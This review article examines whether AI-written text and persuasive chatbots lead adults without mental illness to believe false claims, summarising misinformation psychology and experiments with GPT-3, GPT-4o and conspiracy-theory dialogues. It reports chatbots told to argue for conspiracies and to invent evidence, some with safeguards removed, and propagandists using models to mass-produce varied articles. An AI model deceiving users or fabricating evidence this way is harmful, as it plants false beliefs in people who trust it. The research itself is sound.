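# Can Persuasive AI Spread False Beliefs Among People Who Are Not Mentally Unwell?

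## How do mentally healthy people come to believe false things?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn to produce text. People ask these chatbots about medicine, politics, law and their own lives, and the answers are equally fluent whether or not they are right. A chatbot may argue for a falsehood because its operator told it to, state an error with full confidence, or agree with a user who is mistaken. Researchers want to know how this affects people's beliefs, and in particular whether it leads adults with no mental illness to believe false things.

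People believed many false things before chatbots existed, and psychologists have spent decades studying how they come to believe them. Their findings are the baseline for judging any effect of AI.

A false belief here means confidence in a factual claim that the best available evidence contradicts, such as the claim that vitamin C prevents infections. Psychiatrists use "delusion" more narrowly, for a fixed false belief that resists contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not share. The vitamin C belief is not a delusion, because many people share it and someone who holds it would probably give it up if a doctor went through the evidence. Conspiracy theories are more like delusions because they are hard to correct. But many people share them, and *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that an AI's counterarguments weakened people's belief in them, even when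 that belief was strong.

"Not mentally unwell" can mean that a person has no psychiatric diagnosis, has never had a mental illness, or has no symptoms now. A person can meet one of these definitions but not another. Someone whose depression no doctor has noticed has symptoms but no diagnosis, and someone who recovered from a psychotic episode ten years ago has a history of mental illness but perhaps no symptoms.

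Most persuasion experiments don't screen participants for mental illness. Costello and colleagues recruited US adults online and then excluded people who failed attention checks, took part on a phone, described no conspiracy theory or doubted the one they described. None of their listed criteria concerned mental health. So the "ordinary adults" in this literature are usually whoever signed up, and some of them will be unwell. This could matter because people with symptoms of depression or anxiety were more likely to believe misinformation in earlier research summarised in *Associations between susceptibility to online health misinformation, health risk behaviors*.

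### Meeting, accepting, keeping and passing on

A falsehood spreads in four steps: a person encounters it, accepts it, keeps it and passes it on. van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) model most of these steps in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. In their model, exposure to misinformation raises belief, and belief raises sharing. Exposure can also lead directly to sharing, because people sometimes share claims they don't believe, for the social reward or because the claim is entertaining.

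Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. By this definition, even a true statement can be misinformation if it misleads. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline from early 2021 about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nothing in the headline was false, but it implied that the vaccine caused the death, and there was no evidence for that at the time. The story became the most shared on Facebook that quarter.

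According to van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation typically has a very large effect on beliefs, a modest effect on attitudes and a small average effect on intentions. In one randomised trial they cite, five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines slightly lowered the number of people who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. Because these effects differ in size, it matters which of them an AI study measured. Many measure support for a policy, and a change in support doesn't show that anyone has come to believe a false claim.

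### Are people credulous by default?

Researchers argue most about the acceptance step. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. In a typical experiment, participants read sentences about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them while the signal appeared. As Gilbert's team predicted, people who missed the signal "false" later remembered the sentence as true.

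In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) objected that participants had no reason to spend effort on learning that a Monishna isn't a star, because the information didn't matter to anyone. When other experimenters repeated the design with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues argued that humans have mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which check a message and its source before the person believes it. They compared this to walking through a crowd, where people stroll without fear of collision only because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else, and more when somebody lurches.

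Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, later extended the argument. He holds that people reject most messages that conflict with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments, and that propaganda and advertising therefore mostly fail.

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine writes that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then they don't even consider that they perhaps shouldn't. He regards this as sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without such trust, but it also allows liars to deceive people. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports figures from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who pooled more than 200 studies of lie detection. People's judgements were correct 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They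 correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which means they believed 53% of the lies.

Levine and Sperber both think that people trust a great deal and that suspicion can be aroused. They mainly disagree about whether people check what they are told all the time or only when something prompts them. Sperber and colleagues ask how anyone would notice grounds for suspicion without already being on watch. Some evidence supports their view. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites experiments in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted their knowledge, even when they were told to ignore the contradiction. But a reader can notice a contradiction without rejecting the claim.

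Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who also worked on the conspiracy experiments above, point to inattention instead. They argue that people can often tell true from false but don't try, because they are thinking about something else, such as whether a post is funny or whether their friends will like it.

### How well people tell true news from false

Hundreds of experiments have shown people real headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false, and asked how accurate each one is. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), one of two recent meta-analyses of these experiments, combined 303 estimates from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 estimates, and the average gap was large, at 1.12 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers spread). In the studies with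 individual data, about 80% of participants did better than guessing.

Pfänder and Altay also found that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news. The difference is small (0.32 SD) and did not vary clearly between political news, COVID-19 news and other topics. Within political news, people were excessively sceptical of headlines that went against their own side but showed no clear bias on headlines that favoured it. Pfänder and Altay note that most of the news people see is true, so this needless doubt may distort people's picture of the world more than gullibility does.

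Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, analysed 256,337 raw judgements by 11,561 people in 31 US experiments. Accuracy was 68%, well above chance, but nearly one judgement in three was wrong. They found no overall lean towards "true" or "false". This appears to conflict with the lean towards doubt in Pfänder and Altay's data, but probably not deeply. Sultan and colleagues analysed a choice between true and false, and Pfänder and Altay's lean was less than half as large on yes-or-no questions (about 0.2 SD) as on four-point scales (about 0.5 SD).

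Sultan and colleagues also looked at who does worse. They separated the ability to tell true from false and the general habit of saying "true", which earlier researchers had often mixed up.

| Characteristic | Ability to tell true from false | General lean |
|---|---|---|
| Older age | Better | Towards "false" |
| Stronger analytical thinking | Better | Towards "false" |
| More formal education | No clear difference | Slightly towards "true" |
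| Republican (compared with Democrat) | Worse | Slightly towards "true" |
| Headline suits one's own politics | No clear difference | Towards "true" |

The education result is surprising, and it conflicts with other studies reported by van der Linden and colleagues, in which more educated people endorsed less misinformation. The analytical thinking result fits the inattention account reasonably well. People who stop to reflect do better, as we would expect if people can tell true from false but often don't use that skill. But this is only a correlation, and reflective people may simply know more.

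The 68% is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, asking people to rate accuracy makes them think about it, and nobody prompts them to do so when they are scrolling or chatting. Second, the headlines were chosen by fact-checkers, who pick out claims that are already conspicuous. Pfänder and Altay found three papers in which headlines were instead collected automatically and rated shortly after publication, by 10,170 US participants in total. Those participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and they leaned towards believing. A chatbot's mistake is more like these fresh headlines than a famous hoax, because no fact-checker has seen it yet.

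The gap between 54% for lies and 68% for headlines suggests that people do best when the message itself contains clues. In lie detection experiments, people watch faces and listen to voices, and most of the cues they use are worthless. False news is often more sensational or more slanted than true news, so readers can find clues in its content.

### Repetition, sources and corrections

Repetition is the best-established influence that makes a claim more believable without making it more likely to be true. People judge statements they have seen or heard before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Van der Linden and colleagues report that the effect occurs even with claims that contradict what people know, and that the first few repetitions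 increase belief the most.

Six of the headline experiments, with 2,619 participants, give a rough measure of familiarity's effect because researchers also asked whether each headline looked familiar. Sultan and colleagues found that familiarity made people more likely to answer "true", and that its effect was stronger than that of anything else they examined (an estimate of 1.03, against 0.29 for headlines that suited a person's politics). It did not affect their ability to tell true from false, so they judged familiar true headlines more accurately and familiar false ones less accurately. Part of this association may arise because people call a headline familiar when it sounds plausible, but experiments that manipulate repetition directly show that this cannot fully explain it.

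How credible a false claim seems also depends on where people read it. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) tested this with 405 people in Poland, who each read four short health texts, two true and two false. One false claim was that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no drugs. Each person saw all four texts in one format, either as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5. The format made no difference to the ratings of true texts, which averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 in all three. False texts averaged 2.17 as articles, 2.56 as chatbot replies and 2.83 as forum posts.

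The chatbot format raised the credibility ratings of false texts by about 0.4 points, and the forum format raised them more. The forum screenshots included a username that hinted at medical expertise, which may explain part of the forum's larger effect. Participants were mostly young women, and many were students, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide. They still rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones in every format.

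The evidence on whether showing the source helps people judge claims is mixed. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when the outlet's name was visible, while Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference between studies that showed it and studies that didn't. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that the attributed source did not appear to affect whether people believed false health claims. Perhaps a source label helps when readers know the outlet's reputation and does little otherwise.

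Then there is keeping. A false claim can go on shaping what people think after they have met a correction, and researchers call this continued influence. It rarely takes the dramatic form in which a correction makes someone believe the falsehood more; van der Linden and colleagues describe such backfire effects as fairly rare. More commonly the correction works partway. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues had an AI rebut each participant's own conspiracy theory, point by point and with evidence. Average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. Of the 315 people who had leaned towards believing, 52 ended up leaning against. That is a strong result by the standards of this field, and it left five in six of them on or above the midpoint. (Continued influence in the strict sense is when people remember a correction and still reason from the false claim, which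 this experiment did not test.)

### What changes when the speaker is a fluent machine

None of these accounts is about chatbots, but each has implications for them. Kubsch, who works on science education, starts with people's vigilance toward claims. He describes a quick check that compares every claim with the beliefs it brings to mind, and a slower, more effortful examination that people begin only when the quick check gives them reason to.

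His example is a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI says that each bounce "uses up" energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject the answer at once. If the AI instead says that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy, the answer is still wrong, because gravity does an equal amount of positive work as the ball falls. But the student won't notice a contradiction in the quick check, and the terminology sounds expert, so many students who know enough physics to find the error will never look for it.

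Confidence and fluency are some evidence that a human speaker is right, because a person who is confidently wrong loses reputation. Kubsch argues that training a model towards what readers like makes it sound confident and fluent without that risk. He therefore answers Mercier that people's vigilance still works, but the cues it relies on no longer indicate what they used to. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues similarly and calls such traits "honest non-signals". The chatbot really is fluent and helpful and has no commission to earn, but none of this shows that it is right. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users might even be more vulnerable. His paper is a hypothesis, and he allows that people may learn to discount a chatbot's polish much as they learned to discount advertising.

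More of Mercier's position holds up than Kubsch suggests. The check on a claim's content doesn't depend on who makes the claim, so people should reject any falsehood that contradicts something they firmly know. If vigilance is the right account, a fluent machine should do the most harm where people know little or where the false claim fits what they already think. It should also do harm where it can produce arguments that look good, because Mercier agrees that good arguments persuade people.

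Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people in the default state "correctly believe honest messages and are duped by lies." If this extends to chatbots, whether users end up with true or false beliefs would depend mostly on whether the chatbot is right. In Levine's theory, a warning should help by triggering suspicion. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, compared with 10.9 points without the warning, which suggests that knowing a persuader's aim is a weak trigger for suspicion. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and it didn't test warnings about lies, because the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories.

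If inattention is the main problem, people who absorb an error in passing should catch it when asked directly whether it is true, and simple reminders should help a lot. Reminders would help much less in the bouncing ball example, where the student has to know some physics and recognize that it applies.

### How to read a persuasion result

The shifts in belief reported in later sections are easy to misread. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, for example, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and an LLM restated it in a standard form. The participant rated the restated belief from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked with an AI that argued against the theory, and rated the same statement again. The average rating fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9.

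Some of that drop might have happened without the arguments. The researchers kept only people who started at 50 or above, and people selected for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time because some of them scored high by chance. This regression to the mean is one reason to use a control group. The control group talked with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, and their confidence fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting that from the original drop leaves an effect of about 13 points from the arguments.

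To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the SD. Initial ratings in this experiment had an SD of about 15, so 13 points is 0.88 SD. The choice of SD can change the result substantially. In the first experiment, confidence fell by 10.9 points, and ratings had an SD of 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Costello and colleagues divided by the average of the two SDs and reported 0.54. Dividing by the earlier SD alone would have given 0.70 for the same change.

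The same average change in belief can also come from very different individual changes. Suppose an AI argues for a false claim and people's mean confidence in it rises by 12 points. Everyone might have gone from 20 to 32, in which case they are all a bit less sure that the claim is false, but nobody believes it. Or 15% of people might have gone from 10 to 90 while the rest did not change. The mean rise is the same (0.15 × 80 = 12), but about one person in seven now confidently holds a new false belief.

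Two other numbers help distinguish these cases. One is the share of people who crossed the midpoint, which in the second experiment was 23.1% after the AI's arguments and 1.5% in the control group. The other is the standard deviation, which would stay the same if everybody shifted by the same amount. In the first experiment it rose from 15.6 to 24.6, so people must have moved by quite different amounts.

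The same arithmetic limits how much unscreened samples can mislead. Suppose one participant in ten is mentally unwell and only those people respond to the AI. To raise the average by 12 points, each of them would have to move 120 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. If one in four is unwell, each would have to move 48 points, which is possible but a large shift. A 2-point rise in the average is easier to explain this way, because one participant in ten could produce it by moving 20 points.

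## Do readers believe false text written by AI?

The simplest case to study is one-way reading, where a person reads a post, article or explanation written by an AI without any conversation, so any effect comes from the text alone. The early experiments used GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT and which wrote far worse than current models.

### The GPT-3 experiments

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people tweets from a set of 220 and asked whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. The set covered 11 topics that attract misinformation, including vaccines, climate change and the shape of the Earth. It had equal numbers of true and false tweets by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users.

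Participants believed 11% of the false tweets written by GPT-3 and 8% of those written by people. The difference is probably real, but it is small. They were also more likely to believe GPT-3's true tweets, and by a wider margin, accepting 84% of them compared with 72% of the human ones. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's tweets were easier to read, and participants did judge them faster.

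As in the headline experiments, being asked about accuracy and seeing well-known hoaxes probably made people harder to fool than they would be elsewhere.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) chose less familiar claims and came closer to measuring a change in belief. They started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new articles.

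In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each. They also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading anything about them, which provided the baseline.

| What people read about the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
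| GPT-3's articles, written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, better instructions and best of three per topic | 52.7% |

A single article by a weak model therefore raised agreement by 19 percentage points. The figure in the last row is inflated, because the researchers picked the best articles by how well they persuaded these same participants, and some of those articles will have done well by luck.

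Not every new agreement was a false belief, since Goldstein and colleagues describe only "several" of the six claims as false or debatable. One claim, that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall, is a plain question of fact. The topics also help to explain the size of the effect. Few Americans know much about oil fields in Syria, so the article about them contradicted little that readers already knew. The vigilance account predicts that fluent falsehoods will be most persuasive in such cases.

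### What newer models have changed

In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) ran a much larger test in spring 2025, with about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each person saw eight short illustrated news items about the war in Ukraine. Half the items were fake, and half were written by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Participants didn't learn which were which until the end.

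People rated 34% of the fake items as "mostly" or "completely" real, compared with 57% of the real ones. Whether an AI or a human had written the items made little difference in any group of readers. On a four-point scale of how real the items seemed, readers in countries that don't border Russia or Ukraine gave the AI's fake items an average of 2.19 and the human ones 2.14. Education and a habit of thinking reflectively helped people tell real items from fake ones.

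This is a narrow test of what AI can do. The researchers gave GPT-4o each human-written headline and asked for a similar but more detailed one, so it was retelling an existing falsehood. Local experts then translated everything from English, which may have reduced differences in style.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) did find that AI assistance made writing more persuasive, though it tested political opinions, not false facts. British volunteers wrote paragraphs arguing for their views, then edited versions that one of three 2025 models had written for them. In June 2026, 7,996 other people rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, before and after reading one of these paragraphs about each proposition. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further than the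 human ones. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no clear difference where it had changed this least.

Both results are for models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so they can't rule out a larger gap between AI and human text now. But going from GPT-3 to GPT-4o did not obviously make AI-written false news more believable than false news written by people. The topic seems to matter a lot more. People accepted about one in ten false tweets on well-known hoaxes, and about one in three fake items about a confusing war.

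### Is AI text more persuasive than human text?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared AI and human persuaders directly. The two were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 SD in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But individual results varied a great deal, and five of the twelve estimates came from conversations. Most of the studies were about policies or health, and few involved false claims, as the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues did.

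In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out a newer meta-analysis, from the literature search to the statistics, and got a higher estimate of 0.14 SD (0.06 to 0.23). They consider this broadly in line with the human researchers' result, but the two intervals only just overlap. The agents worked from a looser question, which also admitted comparisons with controls that no human had written as persuasion, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI has become more persuasive. The agents also included a study of which messages people prefer, which the lead researcher of the earlier meta-analysis judged irrelevant. Hölbling and colleagues' figure is the better guide to how AI and human writers compare, at least for models up to early 2025.

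Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found that AI and humans were equally persuasive overall, across 121 experiments with 53,977 people. The "AI agents" in these experiments included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so this is weaker evidence about text from language models. The result may be different in conversation, since recent models were more persuasive than even expert humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

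The 0.02 is the difference between AI and human persuaders, and both may be effective, so a tie does not mean that AI has no effect. In the propaganda experiment, an AI that matched the human writers would have raised agreement by 23 points.

Even if AI text is only as persuasive as human text, it matters that AI text costs almost nothing. Suppose a propagandist can pay writers for ten articles a week, or use a model to produce a thousand of the same quality. The thousand articles would persuade a hundred times as many people if each one reached new readers. There aren't enough readers for that, so the real increase would be much smaller. Robb Willer, whose team studies AI political messages, told Stanford University (2025) that the small shifts in opinion they found wouldn't "destabilize society", but he thought foreign or domestic actors might use AI agents to flood social media.

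Publishing more articles could help a propagandist even if the audience doesn't grow. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a model can rewrite one story in many styles and wordings, so the articles seem to come from different people and are harder to detect. Readers would then see the same claim repeatedly, which makes it more believable. The operator also doesn't need to write good English. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that at least one Russian-backed site has already used AI to publish more without becoming less persuasive.

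### When AI explains why a falsehood is true

People also use AI to check claims they have read elsewhere. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Each of 1,192 US participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong, which participants learned only at the end. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

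| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |
| False trivia | +1.19 | No clear effect |
| True trivia | −2.57 | No clear effect |

These figures are points on the five-point scale. They appear to compare wrong verdicts with right ones and, if so, people moved less than this from where they started. The verdict alone accounted for most of the effect. For trivia, such as the colour of an aircraft's black box, people seem to have just believed the AI. The AI also did more damage by calling true statements false than by calling false ones true, which is easy to overlook when research concentrates on belief in fake news.

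Explanations were less persuasive when they didn't support GPT-3's verdict. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive healthcare, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 called this true because the organisation was launching a bus tour, but a bus tour wouldn't make the headline true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with logically invalid explanations like this than with valid ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic might protect them. That is plausible, but they found no such effect for true headlines or trivia. Logic also wouldn't help readers spot an invented fact in a valid argument. GPT-3 supported a false headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook by stating that he had offered to buy it, which he hadn't.

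People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after such an explanation.

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive AI is more convincing than honest AI, is less well supported. It is based on how far people's ratings moved, and an honest verdict often confirms what the reader already thinks. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest verdict, but down by three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations could therefore move ratings further even if people found both kinds equally convincing.

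### Can readers spot AI text, and do labels help?

Readers are bad at recognising AI text. In Spitale and colleagues' tweet quiz, participants recognised only 37% of GPT-3's tweets as AI. They judged the other 63% to be human, the same share as for tweets written by people. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found that even readers with a background in machine learning struggled to pick out AI-written research abstracts.

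Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text would be of limited use anyway in judging whether it is true. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) points out that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, and that asking study participants only "real or fake?" mixes up who wrote a text with whether it is true.

A label could tell readers that AI wrote a text, which they can't see for themselves, and several studies find that labels make readers more suspicious. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label lowered perceived accuracy but had few other effects. Stefkovics and Gere cite two experiments in which labelled headlines lost credibility even when they were true or when a human had written them. Such suspicion doesn't help readers tell true from false. In one study of science posts, labels even made false posts more credible and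 true ones less credible, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026).

Suspicion of the source also doesn't seem to make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written arguments about public policies and attributed them to an AI, a human expert or nobody. The sample was 1,601 US residents, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to attitudes, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the messages.

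Those messages weren't necessarily misleading. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, however, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write misleading, one-sided articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. In the second of two experiments, the article contained invented experts and statistics. Across both experiments, 1,223 people read either a harmless article or a misleading one attributed to ChatGPT or to a fictional human.

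The misleading articles shifted readers' reasoning about the economy, and the byline made no significant difference. Some participants first read a warning that AI can be biased and can fabricate evidence. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. In the second experiment the reduction was close to significant, so a small benefit is possible. A correction after the article did reduce its influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers were more sceptical but didn't know enough about the subject to find the flaws.

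### Does "credible" mean "believed"?

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that much of the research on AI text asks whether people find it credible, trustworthy or persuasive. When people rate a false text as credible, the rating doesn't necessarily show that the text led them to believe something false. That depends on what the researchers asked and what they compared the text with.

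| Study | What readers judged | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | Whether a tweet was true | Human tweets |
| Stefkovics and Gere | How real a news item seemed | Human news items |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Agreement with an article's main claim | The same claims without an article |
| Danry and colleagues | Whether a statement was true, before and after a verdict | Right verdicts, and verdicts without explanations |
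| Spearing and colleagues | Agreement with statements about economic policy | A harmless article |

The first two studies did not measure what people believed beforehand. Someone who already believed that vaccines cause autism would have marked a false tweet about it as true, whoever wrote it. The comparison between AI and human text is still fair, but the 11% and the 34% include readers who already held the false belief, so they are not the shares of readers whom the AI misled.

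Ratings of a text's quality are a less direct measure of belief. Röttger and colleagues' readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the human ones on a 100-point scale, but the AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' minds by 1.41 points more. Hayes and Meader (2026), in *Leading and Misleading*, likewise found that AI's lead over human authors was smaller for attitudes and behaviour than for their other measures, and concluded that message quality is a poor measure of persuasion. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of how effective a message seems may overstate its real effect. Two of their twelve estimates relied only on such ratings.

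People may also accept a claim from a text they don't trust, so distrust doesn't show that they disbelieve it. In Goldstein and colleagues' study, only 38.7% of readers called the original propaganda trustworthy, but 47.4% agreed with its main claim after reading it. Some of them will have agreed already, but a study that measured only trust would still have missed most of the propaganda's effect.

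The best evidence that AI text creates false beliefs comes from Goldstein and colleagues and from Danry and colleagues, who both asked about specific claims and had something to compare the answers with. Both teams measured belief within minutes of the reading and then, rightly, told participants that some of what they had read was false, so neither experiment can show how long the beliefs would have lasted.

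## Can a chatbot told to argue for a falsehood change minds?

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to the reasons a person gives for believing or doubting a claim. Whoever runs the chatbot can also choose which side it takes through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see.

Researchers first used such conversations to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Across two experiments with 2,044 believers, belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

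The journal *Science*, which published that study, has since alerted readers to errors in it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs"* that the published analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error. The main finding is probably sound. The researchers report that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, and they released the corrected data in September 2026. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

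If an AI can argue people out of a conspiracy theory, it may also be able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They published three experiments in January 2026 and later added a fourth, with 3,996 US adults taking part across all four.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

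Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. As in *Just the Facts*, an AI restated the theory in one sentence and the participant rated it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

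The system prompt told the chatbot to make the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert and, in three of the four experiments, invent evidence if that helped. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that the information might be inaccurate. They typically sent four or five messages totalling about 120 words, and the AI wrote an average of 820 to 2,580 words, depending on the experiment.

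The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants started at about 55, so those who heard the case for the theory ended at about 69 on average. They had gone from being unsure to leaning towards the theory, but were still some way from being convinced.

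The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o that was available to the public at the time, and the results were similar. In both experiments, the AI was on average no better at persuading people of the truth than of the conspiracy theory. However, very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory.

Not every rise in belief was a new false belief, because some participants chose theories that are still in dispute, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Others chose theories that the evidence plainly contradicts, such as the faked Moon landings. The experiments also deliberately used undecided participants. Moving someone from 55 to 69 is presumably easier than moving them from 5 to 19, and these experiments don't show how the AI would have affected people who firmly rejected a theory.

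There was no control group that talked about something else, so we can't tell how far ratings would have drifted on their own. This matters less for the main result, because any drift should have affected both groups equally, and they still moved 25.7 points apart. Drift could fully explain the rise in belief only if ratings would have climbed 13.6 points without anyone arguing for the theory. In *Just the Facts*, the control group's ratings moved by only 1.4 points.

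A small drift in ratings could change which effect was larger, though. If ratings would have risen by 1 point anyway, the AI's real effects were 12.6 points for the theory and 13.1 points against it. So the first experiment shows that the two effects were similar, but not which was larger.

### Could a vulnerable few account for the average?

The researchers did not report screening anyone for mental illness, so a small group of unusually suggestible people may have produced most of the 13.6 points. The paper includes no calculation to test this, but its figures allow a rough one.

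Someone who starts at 55 can rise by at most 45 points. If only a minority of participants responded to the AI, and each of them became completely certain, that minority would have to be about 30% of the participants (13.6 / 45) to raise the average by 13.6 points.

Only 7% of participants moved 40 points or more. Even if each of them rose by the full 45 points, they contributed about 3.2 points to the average. The other 10.4 points must have come from people who moved by less than 40, which would take at least 26% of participants. So at least a third of participants must have moved towards the theory. If the people in the second group moved by a more realistic 20 points each, about 59% of participants must have moved.

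(People who start lower have more room to rise. If all of the 7% had started at 26 and ended at 100, the minimum would be about 28% of participants instead of a third.)

The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that about 6% of adults had a serious mental illness in 2022, and about 23% had any mental illness. For groups of those sizes to produce the whole effect alone, belief ratings would have had to rise by 227 points per person in the smaller group or 59 in the larger one, but very few people's ratings moved by even 40 points.

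This calculation assumes that mental illness was roughly as common in the sample as in the country. The rate could well have been higher, since people who take online surveys aren't a random sample of the population, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion. Many of the people whose beliefs shifted were probably not mentally ill, though the calculation can't show that healthy participants' beliefs shifted as far as those of unwell ones.

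Costello and colleagues also used a machine-learning method on all four experiments together to look for characteristics that predicted whose beliefs would move most. For each person, they estimated how much higher belief in the theory would be after arguments for it than after arguments against it. This gap was 17.5 points even in the least movable quarter of participants, and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter, which also suggests that the effect was widespread.

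| Characteristic | Estimated difference in the gap |
|---|---|
| More trust in AI | 5.4 points larger per SD |
| Frequent use of AI | 4.2 points smaller |
| More education | 1.6 points smaller |
| Politics, religiosity, race or age | No reliable difference |

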